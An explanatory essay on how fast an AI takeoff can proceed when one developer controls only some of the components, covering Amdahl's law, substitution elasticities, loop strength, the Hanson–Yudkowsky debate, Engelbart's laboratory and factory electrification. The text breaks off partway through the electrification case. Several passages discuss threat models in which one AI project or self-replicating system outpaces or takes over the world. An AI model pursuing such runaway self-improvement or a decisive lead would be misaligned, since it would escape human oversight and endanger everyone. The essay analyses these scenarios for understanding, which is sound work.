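# Takeoff speed when one developer cannot improve most of a system's components

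## What a takeoff is, and what it means to control only some of the parts

In artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is a period in which improvements speed up further improvements, so that capability grows much faster than before. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a still better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Later writers use "takeoff" more loosely, sometimes for a process in which people still do much of the research, and sometimes for the growth of a whole economy.

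Unlike the machine in Good's argument, most capable systems are not one thing that a single designer can improve. A large AI model runs on chips that one company designs and another manufactures, using machines from a third. It needs electricity, it learns from data that millions of people wrote, and people test it before the public can use it. A developer (any firm, laboratory or project that makes its own decisions about what to improve) can improve some of these parts but has to use the rest as others provide them. How fast and how far the system can improve therefore depends partly on things the developer does not decide.

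### Speed, size, and who rises

People who disagree about takeoff are often talking about different quantities. Matthew Barnett's 2020 survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collects about a dozen definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time it takes to get from a roughly human-level system to one that far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, looks at the world economy instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even this would be extremely rapid by historical standards.

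Both definitions concern takeoff speed, the calendar time that the rise takes. Takeoff size is how far capability or output rises before the process slows down. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, sketch scenarios in which high speed and large size do not go together. In one, AI systems improve their own software very quickly, but the process slows after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it). In another, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because it has to wait for new chips and factories, but the total rise is far larger because the physical limits are so distant.

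A takeoff can be local or system-wide. In a local takeoff, often called "foom", one developer outgrows the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a description of this scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, a leading critic of the idea. A small team with tiny resources finds a powerful innovation in AI design. Its system uses that innovation to find more, and within days to months it is better at innovating, or at stealing, than everyone else put together. Hanson compares this to the plot of a comic book about a super-villain. He objects to the unevenness of the growth, not its speed. He has also argued that machine intelligence could make world output double in a matter of months, with many projects growing together. That would be a very fast system-wide takeoff, in which developers use each other's improvements and none gets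 far ahead. So the world could still change quickly even if no laboratory can overtake it.

It also matters which abilities are rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output, and shows that the narrow ability can accelerate without the broad ones. A laboratory might therefore measure a takeoff in its own work while the wider economy hardly changed.

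### Components outside a developer's control

A component is any part a system needs to work or improve, such as a model, a tool, a chip, a factory, a dataset, a supplier or a task that a person performs. A developer's in-house share, written *s*, is the fraction of the progress it relies on that it produces itself. Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services, describes self-improvement as a continuum from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself, with little outside help. Good's machine has an in-house share close to 1, and actual developers have lower shares.

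A component can lie outside a developer's control because someone else owns it. According to Davidson and colleagues, whoever owns today's AI chips and algorithms could run a takeoff in software alone, but a takeoff that also needed better chips would involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Money does not remove this dependence quickly. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the United States cutting itself off from trade. The country would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch machine maker ASML has learned before it could produce more chips. A component that someone else owns may still improve quickly, but it does so on its owner's schedule, and the developer's rivals can usually buy it too.

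Other components are physically slow to change, whoever owns them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months. Producing enough new chips to matter takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years, even for a developer that already owns one.

Sometimes nobody knows how to improve the component. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the reliable use of AI systems to oversee other AI systems as an unsolved problem. A developer might not let a new model build its successor until someone has checked that the model is trustworthy. As long as only people can do that check, it can go only as fast as people work, and neither a larger budget nor a cooperative supplier changes this. A single component can also face all three obstacles. A successor to today's most advanced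 chip-printing machines would come from another company, take years to build, and depend on discoveries that no one has made.

### Two rules for a partial speed-up

To see how much a developer gains by speeding up only its own part, suppose the in-house share is 0.3 and AI makes the in-house work ten times faster while everything else continues at the same pace.

If inside and outside progress simply add up, the total is 0.7 from outside plus ten times 0.3 from inside, which comes to 3.7 times the old pace. In general, speeding the in-house share *s* by a factor *m* multiplies total progress by

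$$1 + s(m - 1).$$

This rule fits improvements that are useful independently of one another. If a laboratory finds some efficiency tricks itself and reads about others in published papers, it can use its own tricks at once, however slowly the papers appear. The overall speed-up also has no upper limit. Speeding up the same 30% a hundredfold gives an overall speed-up of 30.7 times.

Now suppose that every step has to finish before the next round can begin. Take a round of 100 days, of which 30 go on steps the developer can speed up and 70 on steps it cannot (*s* is now a share of time). Tenfold faster in-house work cuts the 30 days to 3. The round takes 73 days instead of 100, a gain of about 1.37. The general formula is

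$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/m},$$

and it is Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl about how much a job gains from extra processors when part of it must run in sequence. With in-house steps that took no time at all, the round would still last 70 days, so the gain can never exceed about 1.43. The same share and the same speed-up give 3.7 under one rule and 1.37 under the other.

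*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people who work with AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the parts of a task new enough to need human thought correspond to the work that must run in sequence. Cunningham and colleagues find the same arithmetic inside a single AI system. If two necessary processes each use computing power and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency *A* follows $1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2$. If the two start out equally efficient, perfecting one only doubles overall efficiency. They expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress on the easy part is fast, then stalls until someone improves the hard part.

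Amdahl's law assumes that the split between fast and slow steps stays fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that current computer hardware no longer meets, and it is doubtful outside computing too. A developer who finds one step very slow will look for ways to do less of it. People may also change the job. Under Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's, they use extra processors to do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. A developer's position usually lies somewhere between the two laws, so it would help to measure where.

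### How well fast parts make up for slow ones

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that goes with a one-percent change in the rate at which one can replace the other while output stays the same. The usual way to put it to work is the constant-elasticity formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

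$$Y = \left[wF^{\rho} + (1 - w)G^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here *Y* is output, or the pace of progress. *F* stands for the components that never improve, *G* for those that do, and *w* for the weight on *F*. *Y*, *F* and *G* all start at 1. Both of the earlier rules are special cases of this formula. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and the formula becomes the additive rule, a weighted sum. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

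If 10% of the weight is on components that never improve, and the other 90% improve without limit, output has a ceiling when σ is below 1. In that case ρ is negative, so the *G* term shrinks towards zero as *G* grows, and output approaches $0.1^{1/\rho}$, or $10^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, times its starting level. The ceiling is about 1.8 times at an elasticity of 0.2, 10 times at 0.5 and 10,000 times at 0.8. There is no ceiling once the elasticity reaches 1. The table compares these figures with those for the developer with an in-house share of 30%.

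| Elasticity of substitution | 30% of the weight improves tenfold | 30% improves without limit | 90% improves without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.37 | 1.43 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.76 | 4.2 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2.0 | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes (additive rule) | 3.7 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

A developer who controls 90% of the weight at an elasticity of 0.2 can never double its output, while one who controls only 30% at an elasticity of 0.8 can quadruple it. Takeoff size depends on substitutability at least as much as on the share a developer controls, so one cannot infer much from the number of components a laboratory owns without knowing how badly it needs the others.

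The ceilings can be a long way off, however. In the 10% example, if the improving components get only ten times better, output rises 1.8-fold at the lowest elasticity, 5.3-fold at 0.5 and 7.4-fold at 0.8, so output at 0.5 and 0.8 is similar at first. At 0.8, output passes 7,000 times its starting level only when the improving components are about a hundred million times better. Forethought reports the same pattern for AI research. Across the range of elasticities it finds most likely, roughly 0.83 to 1, the curves stay close together until research labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. An observer in the early stages could easily fail to tell a takeoff with a low ceiling from one with none.

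No one knows the right elasticity with much confidence either. Forethought cites economists' estimates for labour and physical capital that run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which put the ceiling in the 10% example anywhere from 7 to more than 4 million. The estimates also come mostly from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and a takeoff would raise it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms have time to invent ways of working that use less of the scarce input. Critics of the view that bottlenecks will always hold AI back similarly argue that very capable systems would find routes around them. They may be right, but how far systems could do this is an empirical question about each component. I would trust a calculated ceiling much less as a forecast than as a statement of what an assumption implies.

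Moving resources towards the slow part also raises the ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, with an elasticity below 1 between them. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 is 100 times the starting output, compared with 10 times in the constant-elasticity example. The extra factor of ten arises because all the researchers move from the automated tasks to the remaining 10%. If AI then learns to do half of what remains, the ceiling rises to 400 times the starting output. A developer can move its own staff in this way but cannot reassign a chip supplier's engineers.

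### Why loops fade, and why long rounds slow them

Everything so far concerns a single speed-up. A takeoff needs a feedback loop, in which each round of improvement helps produce the next.

Suppose a new tool makes a laboratory's research 10% faster. The faster research yields better AI, which adds another 6%. That leads to a further 3.6%, and so on, with each gain 60% as large as the one before. The gains shrink towards zero and sum to about 25%, including the first 10%. The feedback loop more than doubles the tool's effect, but it fades. If each gain instead led to a larger one, research would keep accelerating.

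Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for algorithms that help to improve themselves. Hold all outside inputs fixed, raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%, and see how much the flow of new improvements increases. An increase of more than 1% makes the growth rate climb as the technology advances, and an increase of exactly 1% keeps it steady. With anything less, growth slows. Improvement need not stop in that case, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The usual reason is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so that, as Tadepalli puts it, each round of progress buys less than the next round costs. (Economists summarise the balance in a number called the returns to research effort, with 1 as the dividing line.)

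Slow components matter because the strength of a loop is the product of the responses along it. If better algorithms hardly improve the system because another part now limits it, that one weak response weakens the whole loop. A loop can therefore start out strong enough to accelerate but weaken later, as the parts that no one is improving become the main limit on the system.

The pace depends on the loop's generation time as well as its strength. The generation time is how long one full round takes, from an improvement to the next improvement it makes possible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates it with a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. At a distance of 30 metres, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap in each round. The steps in AI development are far longer and more varied. Redesigning the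 software scaffold around a model can take seconds, improving the way a model learns from its initial data takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-printing technology takes decades.

A long generation time slows even a strong loop. A loop whose rounds each take a year and double capability will only double it in a year, while one that adds just 10% a week would multiply it about 140 times if it could keep going. Ord proves that if there is any minimum to how short a round can get, capability cannot become infinite by some finite date, however much each round adds. If rounds shrink to that minimum and each then adds a constant percentage, growth becomes an ordinary exponential, perhaps a very steep one, until it nears whatever ceiling capability has.

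Ord argues against working only on the shortest loops, because they cover a tiny part of what makes an AI system better. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold without changing the model inside will probably make some gains and then run out of them. Short loops tend to be the ones a developer controls, so if Ord is right, a developer that controls only those loops will improve its system quickly at first but won't improve it much overall.

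### Four questions for every case

A strong, fast loop does not put one developer ahead if others soon share the gains. Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle to a single country outgrowing the world, and thinks it even less likely, though plausible, that a single company could do so. Its example of copying is OpenAI's o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more computing time to reason. The announcement alone, which included a graph of performance against computing time, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Secrecy has a drawback for a developer that cannot make all its components, because selling its improvements is one way to pay for the rest.

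Four questions follow, and they apply equally to Douglas Engelbart's computer laboratory in the 1960s, to the imaginary toolmaking firm UberTool, and to a whole economy:

1. Which parts did the improver control? The answer gives the in-house share, and shows whether the remaining parts belonged to someone else, were slow to change, or were beyond anyone's knowledge.
2. How well could fast parts stand in for slow ones? On this depends whether there was a ceiling, and how high it was.
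3. How long did one round of improvement take, and could the improver shorten it?
4. Did the gains spread to others? If they did so quickly, the rise was system-wide, however fast it was.

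## Engelbart's laboratory and the imaginary firm UberTool

Late in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson's opening posts are mostly about toolmakers. He thought a firm improving its own tools had much in common with an AI improving itself, and toolmakers have a history we can check.

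In Hanson's terms, one kind of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Engineers use software to design computer chips, and the software runs on chips, so each aids the other. Longer cycles also exist, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If a cycle is short and its links are strong, a set of tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson calls this a storm. Most storms soon end, and he counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

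UberTool is an imaginary company that plans to spend millions on rapidly improving a set of tools that aid one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will reserve its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering this business plan, and what would convince them that it had even a tiny chance of success. The payoff would be so large that even such a chance might justify investing.

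UberTool needs its tools to strongly improve one another, and this has to happen inside one company. When tools improve one another across an industry, the industry can grow quickly, but every firm in it grows at about the same rate because they all buy the same tools. UberTool has to improve faster than the industry using only its own staff, and pay them for years while selling almost nothing.

### A laboratory that built its own tools

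Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, an American electrical engineer, had come closest to trying this. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, in 1951 he had the idea of people working at display screens connected to a vast store of information. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart recalled almost nothing but negative reactions to it, which continued for several years after he joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory in California. A modest Air Force grant and some of SRI's own money eventually paid for a two-year study.

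The resulting report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), set out a plan to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. A person takes in information through limited senses and acts on the world through limited movements. Engelbart wanted to improve what happens in between by redesigning language, tools, working methods and training together. To show how much depends on tools, he had people write with a pencil tied to a brick, which made them far slower. He hoped a machine that let writers cut, copy and rearrange text would have the opposite effect, because they could then try out more drafts and ideas.

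Engelbart recommended that the researchers be the first users of their own inventions and start with computer programming. Programmers with better tools could then write the next set of tools. He called this bootstrapping, and it amounts to a deliberate aid cycle.

By the late 1960s, Engelbart's group had a working system called NLS, funded by ARPA (the Defense Department's research agency), NASA and the Air Force. Users pointed at text with a mouse, edited it on a screen and followed links between documents. The group wrote much of NLS in MOL940, a programming language it had designed for its computer, and used NLS to edit the system's own code. In software, at least, the group could therefore use its improvements to make further ones, and a round of improvement could be short.

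In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Over 90 minutes they saw hypertext, interactive editing, a video link to colleagues at the laboratory and the first mouse shown in public. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone how computer tools could improve one another, and he had a skilled team working on that, though he never suggested that his team might take over the world. Hanson suggested that if one small group could ever get far ahead of everyone else this way, Engelbart's seemed to have the ideal conditions.

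As Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams* (2008), Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing much of anything. Several members went to Xerox's new research centre in nearby Palo Alto, including Bill English, who had built the first mouse. Researchers there combined the mouse with windows on a personal computer, and Apple and other companies later sold that combination to the public. SRI sold the NLS software to a computer services company, but it never found a large market. The laboratory's keyset, a small device for typing with one hand, never became as popular as the mouse, according to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*.

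Engelbart's group controlled its software, its pointing devices and its work habits. But it bought its computer from a manufacturer and relied on government agencies for funding, and nobody knew how to improve the researchers' brains. Better software could make up for little of this, because a good text editor does not make a slow computer fast or a mediocre designer brilliant.

Engelbart's laboratory is an imperfect test of UberTool, however. Engelbart published his plans and showed his system to a thousand potential competitors, so the case provides little evidence about secrecy. His group might also have achieved more if its money had lasted. But it had working tools and adequate funding for several years, and Hanson judges, without offering measurements, that the tools did not make it radically productive even at improving the tools. If using its tools to build better ones could have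 let the group outpace the rest of the world, some sign of this should have appeared before the money ran out.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson argues that most tools become effective only after thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of people who make and use them. He does not blame the failure on a crucial idea that Engelbart missed, and doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. A small laboratory can supply the founding ideas but not all the small insights that must follow. Secrecy makes the shortage worse because outsiders cannot improve a tool they have never seen.

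Hanson's next post listed fifteen conditions that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Suppose several firms design the next lawnmower or mobile phone. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he calls lumpy design, one firm may get them right and win by a wide margin. With many small choices, each firm's good and bad ones average out, so the firms finish closer together. If there are *n* independent choices of equal importance, the spread between firms, relative to total quality, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 4 choices to 10,000 makes it fifty times smaller.

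Interdependence also narrows the gap. When firms need inputs from each other, part of the winner's gain goes to its suppliers. Information leaks let rivals copy the best design, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. The gap widens if earlier wins help a firm win again, or if the first firm to reach a valuable resource can seize it easily and defend it.

Hanson saw these gaps shrinking over history. The earliest successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, while the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage accumulated from earlier wins explained why human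 brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Hanson had made a broader form of the argument in "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay that he excerpted during the debate. He thinks futurists expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, perhaps because people still picture their ideal home as a small tribe that makes nearly everything it needs. Futurists imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, for example, but hardly anyone is interested in colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, which would be easier to build.

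Hanson regards local takeoff as another such dream. It would require an area of technology in which progress depends only on advances within that area. A small group would have to be able to keep making those advances at will, and the advances would have to be powerful enough to win the world without comparable progress elsewhere. He grants that isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are groups that trade, and they remain far ahead.

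Hanson took up the question again in 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. By then his argument rested on a definition of intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks both brains and computers perform those tasks by combining many specialised modules. Inventing software also draws on many modules, so a system vastly better at it than the rest of the world would need much better versions of thousands of them. Hanson considers that far too much innovation for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets. He compares the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

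He grants that better software makes it easier to write more software. But if this feedback works nearly as well outside the project as inside it, everyone speeds up and the gap hardly widens. He allows one possible exception, a working computer emulation of a human brain. An emulation that almost works is not much use, so the last repair could bring a large and sudden gain. A working emulation would also move existing abilities from people into machines without anyone having to reinvent all the modules.

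The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that improving thousands of abilities takes thousands of separate inventions. Large language models have since given reason to doubt this, because training one model on more text with more computing power can improve its translation, programming and arithmetic all at once. In nine years of AI research, Hanson had never seen a choice of architecture (the overall design of a system) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. That was fair evidence in 2014, but it predates such models.

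### How a 50% improvement becomes 0.5%

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, and explained that computer tools had barely improved the kind of thinking that makes tools. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. A word processor that he expected to improve writing by 20% would then improve it by only 2%, because it cannot help anyone think of a good argument. Similarly, the hard creative part of designing software happens in the brain, through processes that nobody understood well enough to improve. Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart.

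Engelbart's tools also could not give other people his ability as a designer. Yudkowsky uses the shutdown menu in Windows Vista to illustrate how rare good designers are. At Microsoft, 43 people had a say in the menu and discussed it for more than a year, but they produced nothing impressive.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that the size of an improvement matters less than whether it helps to produce the next one. An optimising compiler, for example, makes other programs run faster. If it is applied to its own code, it may run 50% faster, but it gets no better at optimising, so applying it again gains nothing.

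Yudkowsky borrows the letter *k* from nuclear physics to describe loops in which improvements lead to further improvements. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and the reaction grows only if *k* is above 1. For tools, *k* measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky imagines an UberTool whose first gain of 50% leads to another 10% and then another 1%, which together make its staff about 1.67 times as productive. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains, UberTool's capacity rises from a thousandth of the world's to about a six-hundredth.

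Such a firm also gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% better at its own part raises its total progress by only 0.5% under the additive rule, or about 0.33% under Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky expects that a gain this small would easily go unnoticed, since companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that waste more than 10% of their potential.

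A small in-house share weakens the loop itself too. Yudkowsky compares it to a pile of uranium in which only 1% of the material can take part in the chain reaction. In the simplest mathematical version of this,

$$k = sK,$$

where *s* is the in-house share and *K* is the strength the loop would have if the firm produced all its own progress. The loop sustains itself only if *s* is at least 1/*K*. Even with a technology so good that each improvement could lead to another twice as large, the firm would have to produce half of its own progress.

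The table assumes such a technology, with *K* equal to 2. The middle columns show the effect of one 50% improvement in the firm's own work if feedback added no further gains and rivals continued at their old pace.

| In-house share | Gain in total progress | Lead after 20 years | Strength of the loop (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 5 weeks | 0.02 |
| 10% | 5% | 1 year | 0.2 |
| 50% | 25% | 5 years | 1 |
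| 90% | 45% | 9 years | 1.8 |

At a share of 1%, two decades with better tools put the firm about five weeks ahead, and the feedback is negligible. At 90%, the lead would be far greater than nine years because every improvement would lead to a larger one. Even under the additive rule, which favors the firm by ignoring bottlenecks, a small firm with excellent tools gains almost no lead.

Yudkowsky notes that many firms keep trade secrets, but this only adds a small advantage to the progress those firms get from the rest of the world. If UberTool has a tool that makes people 10% more productive, it can give the tool to its own staff or sell it to everyone. Either way, UberTool makes no more technological progress internally than the rest of the world does. Yudkowsky concludes that a firm with no realistic hope of outpacing the rest of the world may as well take part in the wider economy.

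He and Hanson largely agree up to this point. Both think a project that depends on outside progress cannot pull far ahead. They disagree about whether AI could quickly free a project from that dependence.

### Bringing the outside work inside

Yudkowsky argues that if UberTool were itself a mind, it could take over more and more of the intellectual labour that outsiders perform. Engelbart could give his engineers a better editor but could not copy them, whereas a developer can run many copies of an AI. Suppose a firm does 1 unit of the work that produces the advances it uses, and outsiders do 99. If its staff become 50% more productive, its share rises only to about 1.5%. But if it runs enough copies of an AI to do 99 units, its share rises to 50%, and with 891 units it reaches 90%.

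These figures assume the copies can do the outsiders' jobs as well as the outsiders can. Hanson's thousands of modules are a reason to doubt this would happen quickly. The firm would also need computers to run the copies. It would probably buy these computers from someone else, and its rivals could buy them too.

Yudkowsky's other route is through molecular nanotechnology, a form of manufacturing proposed by Eric Drexler in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. A software firm has to buy chips from a company such as Intel and power from an electricity company, and it cannot speed up their progress. In Yudkowsky's account, a full nanofactory could avoid this dependence by making its own solar cells, taking raw materials from its surroundings and building more nanofactories.

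He compares the effects of sending different machines back in time. He guesses that even the Soviet Union could not have used a modern computer to take over the world in 1950, because it would not have had the factories to make more. A nanofactory with a library of designs would be much more dangerous because it could copy itself. Its owner's remaining difficulty would be designing and deploying new devices fast enough.

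Yet Yudkowsky admitted that self-replication comes in degrees. Nobody moves from complete dependence on outside parts to complete independence in a day. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If each copy needs such a chip, the machines can multiply only as fast as the chips arrive, however good they are at making everything else.

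Yudkowsky therefore found it plausible that rivals would stay close together. He imagines 25 countries racing to build self-replicating machines, sharing some results and withholding others. By the time one country's machines can copy themselves from materials in the environment, many others have machines that copy themselves from prepared feedstock. The countries that are behind still have nuclear missiles. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that some replicating machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But a country with a week's lead would still have to design working weapons, which might take much longer than a week.

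He was more worried about a race in which research happens on computers. Suppose several teams already have extremely fast computers and are trying to emulate human researchers on them. One team succeeds a day before the others, and its emulations run at 10,000 times human speed. An hour gives them more than a year of working time. If they use it to reach 100,000 times human speed, the next hour gives them more than a decade. The generation time is so short that a one-day lead is enormous.

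That result depends on fast computers arriving before the emulations do. If the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, Yudkowsky said, the first team to build them would have no special advantage. He expected someone to build a dangerous AI before this future could happen. He argued more generally that races become less stable as competitors do more of their own research and production. Today a laboratory can announce a 50% better battery and nothing may come of it, because someone still has to find an affordable way to make it. If every army could rebuild its equipment within minutes, the same announcement could set off a military crisis.

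He accepted that trade could keep even this world stable. If each group gets most of the research it uses from other groups, a 50% local advantage doesn't spread far, for the same reason as in the 1% example. But he expected AI projects to trade less than nanotechnology projects, because their systems would differ too much in design for one to use another's improvements. This expectation has not held up well so far. Most leading language models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and developers have quickly copied each other's methods.

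Yudkowsky also gave a reason why gradual automation might still end in a sudden acceleration. In a comment on "Dreams of Autarky", he pointed out that automating one operation helps only a little while people still control many of the others, because the process cannot run at full speed until no people are left in it. By Amdahl's law, if automated steps take no time, a process originally done entirely by people becomes 10 times faster when 90% of it is automated and 100 times faster at 99%. Its speed stays limited until the last 1% is automated too. Yudkowsky thought it very likely that automation would be gradual, with human operators managing increasingly large systems and in some cases eventually disappearing.

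Hanson could also accept this calculation and still expect many firms to automate the last steps at about the same time. A local takeoff requires one project's in-house share to become large while its rivals still depend on the outside world. Yudkowsky thought a general mind might achieve this, but Hanson saw no reason why one project would get so far ahead.

### How each has read later progress

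Yudkowsky and Hanson's first major disagreement about evidence from newer AI systems was over the board game Go. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that recent progress by Go programs had confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied that a Go program has a narrow range of abilities, like an ordinary product. A small, secretive team at one firm can sometimes improve one product a great deal, but a large nation that stopped sharing innovations with other nations would hurt itself badly, because it depends on so many different innovations. Hanson thinks an AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be more like the nation than the product. He asked Yudkowsky's side to collect data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI advance are unusually large and general.

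Large language models are a better test because one model can do many kinds of work. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson agreed that the new systems performed impressively on a wide range of tasks and that their architecture seemed to matter substantially, though perhaps no more than in most earlier AI systems. But he wrote that they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He took this as weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly ahead.

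Hanson still expects a very fast system-wide takeoff at some point. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he says the transition to it will probably come in the next few centuries and last about a decade. He still objected to local takeoff because the project would need an advance that was very large, broadly useful and secret for a long time. Each of these properties is rare, and the combination is even rarer.

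*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions the two made during their debate. Its author thinks the world looks much more like Hanson's view, that progress comes from many small insights, than Yudkowsky's, that it comes from a few big ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter objected that the transformer's central idea was very simple, and that the main difference between the two models was probably the amount of computing power.

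Even if the commenter is right, the transformer is a poor example of local takeoff. Researchers at Google introduced it in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. On Hanson's list, this was a lumpy innovation with a large information leak, which allowed another company to take the lead. One big insight is not enough to put a project far ahead of the rest of the world if everyone else can read about it.

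Yudkowsky does not seem to have changed his basic view. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares. According to the review, roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeat the story that circulated on blogs and mailing lists between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI improves itself very rapidly and its values warp beyond recognition in the process.

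Hanson's 2022 observation that AI systems did almost nothing to improve themselves is now out of date. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) reports a study of progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Progress accelerated in late 2025. METR found that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. That looks more like the recursion Yudkowsky expected than Engelbart's laboratory does. But the 80% is a share of the acceleration only, and Anthropic could be producing a much smaller share of all the progress it relies on. It still depends on other firms for its chips, and its rivals can use AI in their research too.

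## Factory electrification and cotton textiles

Engelbart lost his funding before anyone could see whether the slow parts around his software would catch up. Two older industrial cases lasted long enough for us to see. American factories took more than forty years to change from steam to electric power, and the British cotton industry spent nearly a century speeding up first weaving, then spinning, then weaving again. In both cases, one component improved greatly while others it depended on stayed the same, and no single firm controlled them all.

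*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) popularized the comparison between electricity and computing. By then, computers had spread through American business, but productivity growth had slowed. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian, replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same remark about dynamos, which generate electricity.

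Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies, meaning that they have many uses, keep improving, and make it worthwhile for users to invent things that work with them. These complementary inventions can produce most of the benefit, and the original developers usually cannot supply them all.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs factory electrification from the engineering journals of the time. In a typical factory in the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts, about 3 inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines and, through holes in the ceiling, to the floor above. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were working. Turning the shafts alone used between a third and three-quarters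 of the engine's power, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883. Most owners put a large motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but it did not change how the factory floor worked.

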